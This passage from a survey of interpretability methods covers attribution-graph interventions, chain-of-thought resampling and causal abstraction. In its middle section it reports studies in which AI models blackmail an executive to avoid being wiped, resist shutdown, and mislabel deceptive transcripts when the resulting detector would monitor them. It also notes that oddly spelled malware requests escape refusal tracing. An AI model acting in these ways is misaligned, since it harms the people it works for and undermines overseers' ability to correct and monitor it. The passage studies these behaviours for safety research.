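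Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the swap on a much larger scale with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Their program automatically labels features based on how active each one is on a few related prompts. They ran 2,450 swaps, one for each ordered pair of US states, suppressing features from one state's graph and amplifying features from the other's. They compared the labelled groups with two controls.

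| Features changed | Swaps that gave the intended capital (%) |
|---|---|
| Groups labelled with the city, state or capital | 72.8 |
| Features with matching total influence, chosen without labels | 4.2 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0.7 |

Attention could change in response to the interventions in these experiments, which makes them a harder test than one with frozen attention. The 72.8% success rate comes from searching for the best combination of groups and strength for each pair, and the controls also had a search over strengths. Some combinations included features for the target capital. Amplifying "Sacramento" could produce that answer without an intermediate step through California, so not every success is evidence of two-step reasoning.

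The low score for influential features matters for anyone who uses a graph to choose an intervention. Many of the most influential features may be shared by all the prompts, such as those for "capital", and changing these does not favour one state over another. The swap depends on what differs between two prompts, which influence does not measure because it covers only how much a feature contributes to the answer on one prompt.

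Birardi and Paulo also ran the method on three other kinds of question. It succeeded in 78% of swaps between book authors, 42% between company founders and 19% between painters. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones. If inhibiting features weakens the original answer, that is therefore poor evidence that the features were specific to it. A switch to the answer the graph predicts is much better evidence.

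### Predicted influence and measured effects

To test the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the activity of later features changed in the original 18-layer model. The Spearman rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the size of the measured effect was 0.72.

This figure is less impressive than it looks because part of the agreement follows from the experiment's design. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention patterns frozen and, for a few layers after the ablated feature, held the MLP outputs at values computed in advance. They note that a steering experiment under these conditions is "nearly forced" to confirm the direct edges. Effects that pass through several features provide the informative test, but the correlation combines them with direct effects. It also compares only the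 sizes of effects, so it does not measure whether the graph correctly predicts which features an ablation will strengthen or weaken.

In another test, they made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes in all later activations. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the true change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even when the predicted change has the size that minimises the error. So nearly all the error at this layer comes from the direction of the predicted change rather than its size.

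Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate and the size often became badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen LayerNorm denominators cause the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model does not.

The case studies often involve effects that span many layers, yet their interventions usually had the expected results. One reason is that these tests were easier to pass. The researchers changed whole groups of features, checked mainly whether the effects went in the right direction, and usually chose the layer range in which the intervention worked best. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs make much finer predictions than these experiments test.

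Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph for 36 + 59 has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Inhibiting the "ends in 6" feature changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, inhibiting "ends in 9" should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that only the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

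### Answers chosen through attention

Freezing attention removes some of the most important steps from the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph mostly traces its answer, "B", back to the token "B" and to a feature on the tokens after it. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step affected the answer by determining where the model attended. On further investigation, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct options and used interventions to show that they were crucial, but the rest of the mechanism remained conjecture.

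The same problem affects even simple copying. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

An attention score can itself be divided among features. Before the softmax, it is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If the query is q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, the score is

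q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂,

with one term for each pair of features. For "Aunt Sally", a large term should pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of terms, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs for every attention head. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method that explains attention patterns by such interactions and adds them to the graphs. Another approach, described in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread, trains "multitoken transcoders" to imitate attention as well.

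Despite these methods, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. They propose a method for finding a small number of interpretable directions in which queries and keys align.

### Silent features and error nodes

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can miss cases where a feature's inactivity is a cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote answers such as "I can't answer that", and features for familiar people suppress them. Any explanation of why the model confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan has to mention that these "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them unless the researcher already suspects their role and adds them. Ameisen and colleagues found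 them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so the relevant ones are hard to find without such a comparison.

Error nodes cause a different gap because they feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so any path traced back to one ends there. In one example, a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the features involved in the refusal back to the request. The transcoder was probably trained on little text of this kind. This weakness matters for safety work because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

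Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they selected their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

### Shortcuts the original does not take

A graph with small error nodes can still describe the wrong mechanism. The risk is greatest with cross-layer transcoders, because their features can skip layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in the first layer. The average path had 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Shorter graphs are easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, the shorter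 graph omits this.

A Boolean example shows how the two descriptions can fit equally well. Let the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 0 or 1, and suppose the original network computes

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) in layer 1 and y = ReLU(h + x₃ − 1) in layer 2.

So h is 1 when both x₁ and x₂ are 1, and y is 1 when all three inputs are. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce h with one layer-1 feature and y with another, g = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes directly to the output of layer 2. The transcoder has no error on any of the eight possible inputs. Its graph shows y coming directly from the inputs, with no path through h. But if all three inputs are 1 and someone sets h to 0, y falls to 0 in the original model but stays at 1 in the replacement.

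*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this kind of failure in a trained toy model whose true mechanism was known. The cross-layer transcoder represented multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits.

Using a separate transcoder for each layer prevents this shortcut, but a transcoder can still get a single layer's computation wrong. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread demonstrates this with a toy model that computes absolute values and training data that contain repeats. Suppose the layer takes the absolute value of each of ten numbers, and one list of ten appears very often in training. Computing the answer takes up to ten active features, but a single feature that recognises the whole list and outputs the memorised result would incur a much smaller penalty on active features. The note adds that matching the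 original after every layer limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, though they can still differ.

### Tests of planning

A claim that a model plans ahead needs both a graph and an intervention. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

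They then suppressed these features and activated one for "green", found in another poem, at different positions in the text. This affected the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

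Hanna and Ameisen (2026) later used cross-layer transcoders to study planned rhymes and stated in advance what would count as planning. According to Birardi and Paulo, Hanna and Ameisen required features to predict a word before the model writes it and to causally affect that word. Prediction alone would not be enough, because a feature could predict "rabbit" without the model using it to choose the word.

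### Tests on models that handle images

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, which takes both images and text as input. They describe the circuits they traced as genuine causal mechanisms, but they ran all their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. These interventions test whether the circuits describe the modified model, but don't establish whether the original works the same way.

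Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, tested their graphs against the original model, FLUX.1[schnell]. It turns noise into a picture over four steps, guided by a written prompt, and processes text and image in separate streams connected by attention. In each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 most influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The average rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.68 for graphs that explained an image feature and 0.55 for those that explained a text feature. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 in a language model, although the experiments differed. The results for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so a good average does not guarantee that a particular graph is reliable. The graphs came from the published case studies, not from a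 random sample.

Mazur and colleagues tested one prediction from the graphs on finished pictures. On average, the text stream accounted for 90% of the attribution to image features at the first step and 5% at the last, so text features should matter only early on. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. Annotators judged the pictures without knowing which intervention had produced them.

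Another experiment tested whether choosing features to edit from a graph works better than choosing them by simpler methods. FLUX tends to paint a stop sign red even when the prompt specifies a white one. Across eight such prompts, it produced the requested colour in 36% of pictures, and suppressing one feature for red raised this to 56%. Mazur and colleagues then suppressed three more features along with it. The requested colour appeared in 82% of pictures when the extra features came from the graph, and in 77% when they were features often active together with the red one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 14% of pictures, compared with 22% for the other set.

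## Does the reason a model states cause what it does? The blackmail scenario

An attribution graph usually explains one token of a model's output. Reasoning models write many sentences, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and these sentences often contain what look like reasons. If a chain of thought includes "My primary goal is survival" and ends in a threat, most readers conclude that the wish to survive led to the threat. These readers are attributing the output to a sentence rather than a pixel, and researchers can test that attribution by changing the sentence.

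### Blackmail in a simulated office

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in simulated workplaces when they faced replacement, including blackmail in the best-known case. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email at the company SummitBridge. It is 4:53 pm, and the emails show that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and install a system with different priorities. They also show that Johnson is having an affair and is desperate to keep it secret. The chief executive is unreachable, and a sympathetic employee writes that only Johnson can stop the wipe. The prompt gives the model a private scratchpad and tells it to analyse what the situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing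 its goals. Some models then email Johnson and threaten to expose the affair.

Many readers took the models' written reasoning as the explanation of their behaviour. A legal commentary from LawAI quotes GPT-4.5's reference to an "imminent threat of termination to my existence" and argues that the threat of replacement, and the incentives it creates for a goal-seeking system, best explain the behaviour. The commentary does not claim that the models have real intentions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown.

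This explanation contains several causal claims. The threat in the emails might cause the blackmail, and researchers can test this by changing the emails. A written sentence about survival might cause it, and they can test this by changing the sentence. Or a motive might affect the model's actions without appearing in the text, and neither test would settle whether it does.

A chain of thought can affect what a language model does, because the model generates each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far. But the model also samples each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many chains and different actions. Reading one chain therefore isn't enough to tell whether the model would still have blackmailed Johnson without a given sentence.

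### Keeping an idea out of the reasoning

Macar and colleagues tested four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before every sentence in turn and had the model write 100 new continuations each time. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the resulting actions into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning, identifying leverage or self-preservation.

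Their basic measure uses only the continuations that start with a sentence that differs in meaning from the original. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence is present. By this measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. But a deleted idea can return a few sentences later, much as a backup head can take over after an ablation.

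Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard it is to keep a sentence's content out, which they call its resilience. After each resampling, they look for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they cut the chain there and resample again. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the content stops coming back. They then measure the sentence's effect using only continuations in which its content never returns:

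importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(outcome | nothing like Sᵢ from position i onwards) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ present)].

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes and the model chose blackmail 60% of the time with a sentence and 57% without it, the divergence would be about 0.002. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to tell Johnson that his affair will come out, had larger effects.

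Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalisations than causes. They describe this as a null finding that does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role in current models.

The planning sentences can also express a wish to survive, which is one reason for caution. The paper's example is a plan to expose the affair unless Johnson "cancels the wipe", and removing a general declaration about survival leaves this purpose in place. The formula covers only the text from position i onwards, so the emails about the wipe remain, as does any earlier sentence about survival. The experiment shows that one more declaration of self-interest makes almost no difference in that context, possibly because other sentences state the same motive.

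Redundancy is common in other kinds of reasoning too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) deleted single steps, paraphrased them or replaced them with filler. These edits had similar results, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. A strong enough model will reach the right answer when resampled from any step, so no particular step is necessary, although the model may still need to work through the problem.

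The larger effect of planning sentences is also limited evidence about the model's motives. Writing a plan to threaten someone is close to the first step of making the threat, so the effect may show when the model commits itself but not why. Still, a sentence can come just before a decision and have little effect on it. When Macar and colleagues had a model evaluate job applicants, "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was minuscule because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

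### Handwritten and resampled sentences

A researcher can also add a reason against blackmail instead of removing a reason for it. Earlier studies often did this with handwritten text. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would probably not have written the new text at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly might have. To make on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and selected those with the intended meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

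They compared these sentences with three kinds of off-policy text: handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and the same model's sentences from other contexts. The off-policy insertions had small, unstable effects on the rate of blackmail, while the on-policy ones had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. But neither kind of insertion had much effect when the sentences were about self-preservation. This supports the result from removing such sentences. It also measures the rate of blackmail directly, whereas the divergence does not show whether blackmail increased or decreased.

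In the blackmail scenario, models carried on as if nothing had changed after 11% of on-policy insertions and about a quarter of off-policy ones. But on-policy insertions changed the model's immediate plan only slightly more often, 67% of the time compared with 62 to 65% for off-policy ones. On mathematics problems the pattern reversed, and models carried on as before after 32% of on-policy insertions but only 9% of handwritten ones. The larger effects of on-policy edits may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

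In a later presentation, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model ignores or overwrites off-policy text because it treats the text as irrelevant or as not its own. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes the second explanation seem less likely. It found that models detect edits to their own reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and detect edits to other models' reasoning about as well. A model might still react to an edit that it cannot report.

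An ordinary language model's continuation depends on the text so far, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model sampled it or a person typed it. On-policy sentences must therefore work better because of their content or wording. "However, that's speculative" responds to a specific idea in the preceding text, while "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere. Both express doubt, but the effect of adding doubt depends on how it is added, just as the effect of changing total cholesterol depends on how it is changed.

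Even an edit that keeps the meaning can have side effects. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the existing reasoning shortened the chain of thought by about 60% in most models, while inserting random text often lengthened it by more than 50%. If researchers are testing whether a sentence's meaning causes the outcome, an edit that also changes its style can affect the outcome by another route, which violates one of Woodward's conditions for an intervention. Resampling reduces this problem by keeping the text close to what the model would normally write. Pushing internal activations outside their normal range creates a similar problem.

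### A hint the reasoning never mentions

Some influences on an answer never appear in the reasoning. To study one, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

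They then copied the beginning of this chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model complete it 100 times. They repeated this with one more sentence of the chain each time, which showed how the influence of the copied text built up. The method is like activation patching, except that it transfers written sentences instead of activations.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied text got longer, even though it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged" reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all their chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common when the model had seen the hint.

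Part of the increase follows from how they selected the chains. Every chain ended in the hinted answer, so that answer was bound to become more likely as the copied text approached the end. Chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would also show an increase, and comparing the two increases would help isolate the effect of the hint. The experiment shows that the biased text is enough to change the answer, and that a model without the hint does not immediately correct it. It does not measure any influence the hint has on the final answer other than through the text.

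In the study of job applicants, the model evaluated the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Its reasoning almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity. Macar and colleagues fitted a regression in which the presence or absence of certain types of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. This suggests that the names affected decisions partly by changing which qualifications and drawbacks the model wrote about. But the regression is observational, and a name could affect the text and the decision separately.

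A hint can influence a model without appearing in its reasoning, and a motive for self-preservation might do the same. Removing a sentence about survival tests only the effect of that sentence, not of any motive it might express. Macar and colleagues reply that models often need to write out their goals to reason about complex situations, so the weak effect of survival sentences is still some evidence against the motive. This reply is strongest when the model needs the written reasoning in order to act, but a later experiment suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

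### Changing the situation

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) tested a simpler version of the scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro took coercive actions, mainly blackmail and similar pressure, in 42.0% of trials with a scratchpad and 42.4% without one, so the scratchpad was not necessary for the behaviour. However, the model is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned outside the scratchpad before answering.

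Hryszko also told the model that it had been a trusted colleague for 18 months. In the main experiment, this reduced coercion from 41.5% to 19.0%, although the model's goals and available actions were the same. But the added text also said that the model was not being tested, so trust may not have caused the whole reduction. The other three models rarely coerced anyone, so a reduction would have been hard to detect. Claude Opus 4 used coercion in 2.0% of ordinary trials and 1.5% of trials with the trust text, even though the share of its scratchpads containing strategic reasoning fell from 80% to 40%.

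Wording also mattered in a different test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down mid-task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model treated as its main goal. The resistance stopped when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to the original research, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) judge why a model acted by comparing related runs and changing the scenario, and they treat its written reasoning with caution. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made such changes systematically for 15 models, including several released in 2026. The agents had to make decisions that might lead to their own shutdown, replacement or restriction. The agent resisted and the required step did not happen in 24% of episodes when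 it faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when it faced restriction. The share of episodes in which it resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it resisted and cited its task stayed at 12%.

In another comparison, agents labelled transcripts for training a deception detector. They mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. A threat to the agent can therefore be a cause of its behaviour, even if a written declaration about survival has little effect. It is not the only cause, since agents asked to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Lowering the threat made a large difference for Claude Haiku 5.5 but almost none for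 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These comparisons can't distinguish a motive to survive from the imitation of a character who has one. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 models treated the blackmail prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as they expected an AI in such a story to act. At the time, Anthropic's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

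The reduction shows that such training can change the behaviour. Like the successful edits to random attention heads, it is weaker evidence about the original cause, because the new documents might have either replaced a story the model was following or suppressed a motive to survive.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training examples reduced misbehaviour more when they included the model's reasons. Across three tests, including blackmail, training on examples in which the model avoided the harmful action reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on examples that also discussed the model's ethics and values reduced it to about 3%. The model gave these reasons in its visible responses, with its separate reasoning mode turned off.

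## Causal abstraction: testing a whole algorithm against a network

Changing a sentence, a feature or an attention head can show whether it matters to a model's answer, but usually not what it represents or how the model uses it. Causal abstraction tests both at once. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might follow and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The researcher then checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as the theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings.

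A network's weights and equations determine everything it does, so in one sense they already give a full causal explanation of it. But as Millière and Buckner point out, a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. A short algorithm with familiar variables would be more useful, if it is true of the network.

### Adding three numbers

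A post by the Stanford AI Lab introduces the method with a network that correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S1 = a + b, keeps c separately as w, and then outputs S1 + w. The test has four steps:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input, [1, 3, 5]. S1 is 4, w is 5 and the output is 9.
2. Run it on the source input, [4, 5, 6]. S1 is 9, w is 6 and the output is 15.
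3. Run it on the base input again, but set S1 to 9. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network. Record the activation of the part that supposedly holds S1 on [4, 5, 6], and insert it while the network processes [1, 3, 5]. The network should output 14.

Step 4 is ordinary activation patching, here called an interchange intervention. The hypothesis adds an exact prediction for the output, 14, which is not the correct sum for either input.

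The next table shows the swap on two networks that both add perfectly. The first network follows the hypothesis, and the second starts by adding b and c.

| Hidden units | Unit swapped | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = a + b, h2 = c | h1 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| h1 = a, h2 = b + c | h1 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| h1 = a, h2 = b + c | h2 | 1 + 11 = 12 |

Swapping both units of the second network gives 15, so no choice of units gives 14. Without any swaps, the two networks give the same answers. Their input attributions are also the same, with a gradient of 1 for every input and integrated gradients scores of 1, 3 and 5 from a baseline of zero. Patching h1 raises the output by 5 in one network and by 3 in the other, which shows that h1 matters in both, but only the comparison with the algorithm tests whether h1 stands for a + b.

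Trying more sources makes the test stricter. The input [2, 7, 1] also has S1 = 9, so using it as the source must again give 14. If two sources with the same S1 led to different outputs, the swapped part would have to carry information besides S1.

### When an algorithm abstracts a network

The formal definition treats the network as a low-level structural causal model, L, and the algorithm as a high-level one, H. An alignment map connects them. For each variable X of the algorithm, the map specifies a set of the network's variables and how to translate their activations into values of X. These sets cannot overlap, and the map ignores any part of the network that belongs to no set.

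The inputs determine most of the translation. The activation of h1 on [4, 5, 6] must stand for 9, because S1 is 9 on that input. If the same activation also occurs on an input with a different value of S1, the alignment fails. An activation that no input produces has no translation, so the tests use values from other runs rather than arbitrary vectors like those ROME finds when it edits a fact.

Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation of the network's whole state. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every i that has a translation,

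τ(L after i) = H after ω(i).

In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

Checking every case is possible only for small problems. In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Testing one inner variable requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81² = 6,561 combinations. Swapping two variables from separate sources gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes all these tests for the obvious algorithm, which compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

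Causal abstraction predates its use on neural networks. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces it to 2017 work by Rubenstein and colleagues on when two causal models describe the same system consistently. Their motivating example was total cholesterol, which has no single effect on heart disease. Beckers and Halpern then defined abstraction between causal models, including the constructive kind, in which each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level ones. With Eberhardt, they later extended the definition to approximate abstraction. Researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics, according to the 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*.

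An alignment can simplify a network in three ways: by ignoring variables, by merging several into one, and by merging values. Merging values can improve an explanation. If a bird pecks at anything red, "the target was red" is a better explanation of a peck than "the target was crimson", since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. But merging can also discard a difference that matters. Consider a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

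h1 = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h2 = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h3 = x₁ + x₂, output = ½(h1 + h2 + h3).

Merging h1 and h2 into one yes-or-no variable, "x₁ is larger", gives an algorithm that compares the numbers and then selects one. This algorithm fails the swap, although a preprint of *Causal Abstraction* presents it as a successful abstraction of the network. On the base input (5, 2), h1 is 3, h2 is 0 and h3 is 7. On the source input (1, 6), h1 is 0 and h2 is 5. Swapping the source values of h1 and h2 into the base run sets the variable to "no", so the algorithm selects x₂ and outputs 2, but the network outputs ½(0 + 5 + 7) = 6. An algorithm that adds the sum of the numbers to their absolute difference and halves the result correctly predicts 6.

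### Counting the swaps that succeed

Trained networks rarely pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For one variable and n possible inputs,

IIA = (pairs of base and source with matching outputs) / n².

If the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the test reduces to ordinary accuracy. Pairs of different inputs can reveal failures that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly computes "p and q" for all four inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%. The network fails six of 32 tests, which cover 16 input pairs for each of the two variables swapped.

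An IIA of 81.25% is only slightly better than the 75% that a unit with no effect on the output would score. In the algorithm, swapping p changes the answer only if q is true in the base input and p differs between base and source. This happens in 4 of the 16 pairs, so if p is aligned with a unit that has no effect, the network still matches the algorithm in the other 12. An IIA is informative only when compared with a baseline of this kind.

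IIA is one version of approximate abstraction, which replaces the strict condition with a degree of fit. Measuring that fit requires three choices: how to measure the difference between two results, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the differences. For example, suppose a network adds two digits and the proposed algorithm does the same but drops the carry, so that 7 + 5 gives 2. The algorithm matches the network on 55 of the 100 pairs of digits, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. The largest error might matter most for a safety guarantee, while the average might be enough for a rough description.

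*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. Researchers choose them, so two studies can report different IIAs for the same network, algorithm and alignment.

### Variables along rotated directions

In the adding network, each variable has its own unit, but trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide a correct algorithm. Their example computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1 with two hidden units,

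h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Only p = q = 1 reaches this threshold, with a sum of 1.88.

The hypothesis is that the network keeps p and q separate and then checks that both are true. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should change the answer to "true". If we align p with h1, we combine h1 = 0.60 from the source with h2 = 0.94 from the base. The sum is 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

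But h1 and h2 are p and q in a coordinate system rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, the first coordinate is p and the second is q. We then swap the first coordinate, restore the original coordinates and run the rest of the network, which now outputs "true". Of the 32 possible swaps of one variable, two fail when we swap units and none fail when we swap rotated coordinates.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and source, the swap replaces h_b with

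h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b),

where P is the projection onto the subspace aligned with the variable. Only the part of the vector inside the subspace comes from the source. Researchers choose a layer and the number of dimensions in the subspace, and gradient descent finds its orientation by adjusting an orthogonal matrix. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer expected after the swap, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this answer and the network's output. If the algorithm gives a single answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to it.

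Training needs many pairs because a wrong hypothesis can succeed on a single pair if the direction is suitable. In the second adding network, where h1 = a and h2 = b + c, swapping along the direction (0.93, 0.36) gives 14 on the original pair, as the wrong algorithm predicts. With [4, 3, 5] as the source, the algorithm predicts 12, but the same direction gives 12.6. Even with many pairs, swapping along a learned subspace can sometimes create an effect that appears to have already been in the network.

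Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained on hierarchical equality. The algorithm that first compares the objects within each pair reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A search over groups of neurons found no alignment with an IIA above 0.60. Another algorithm stores only the identity of the first object and does the rest in the final step. It solves the task just as well, but its IIA never exceeded 0.55. They measured these scores on the data used to learn the alignments, which raises all the scores somewhat but does not explain the gap between the algorithms.

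A subspace can get a perfect score for a variable and still represent something else. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But when they trained a second rotation to divide this subspace, they could swap the identity of the first word separately, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore held the two words rather than the relation between them, which later layers could compute from the words.

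The same thing can happen in an adding network with h1 = a, h2 = b and h3 = c. Swapping h1 and h2 together gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the original hypothesis predicts, although no unit holds the sum 9. Swapping h1 alone gives 12, which shows that the network still keeps a and b separate. In the hierarchical equality network, this kind of division failed, with an IIA of about 0.5, so that network did seem to store whether the two objects matched.

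### A price range in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model now far behind current ones. Each prompt gave two amounts and then a price, and Alpaca had to answer yes only if the price fell between the two amounts. All amounts were under ten dollars, and the range was between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ranges. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

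Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. The table shows each algorithm's highest IIA across all the places they searched.

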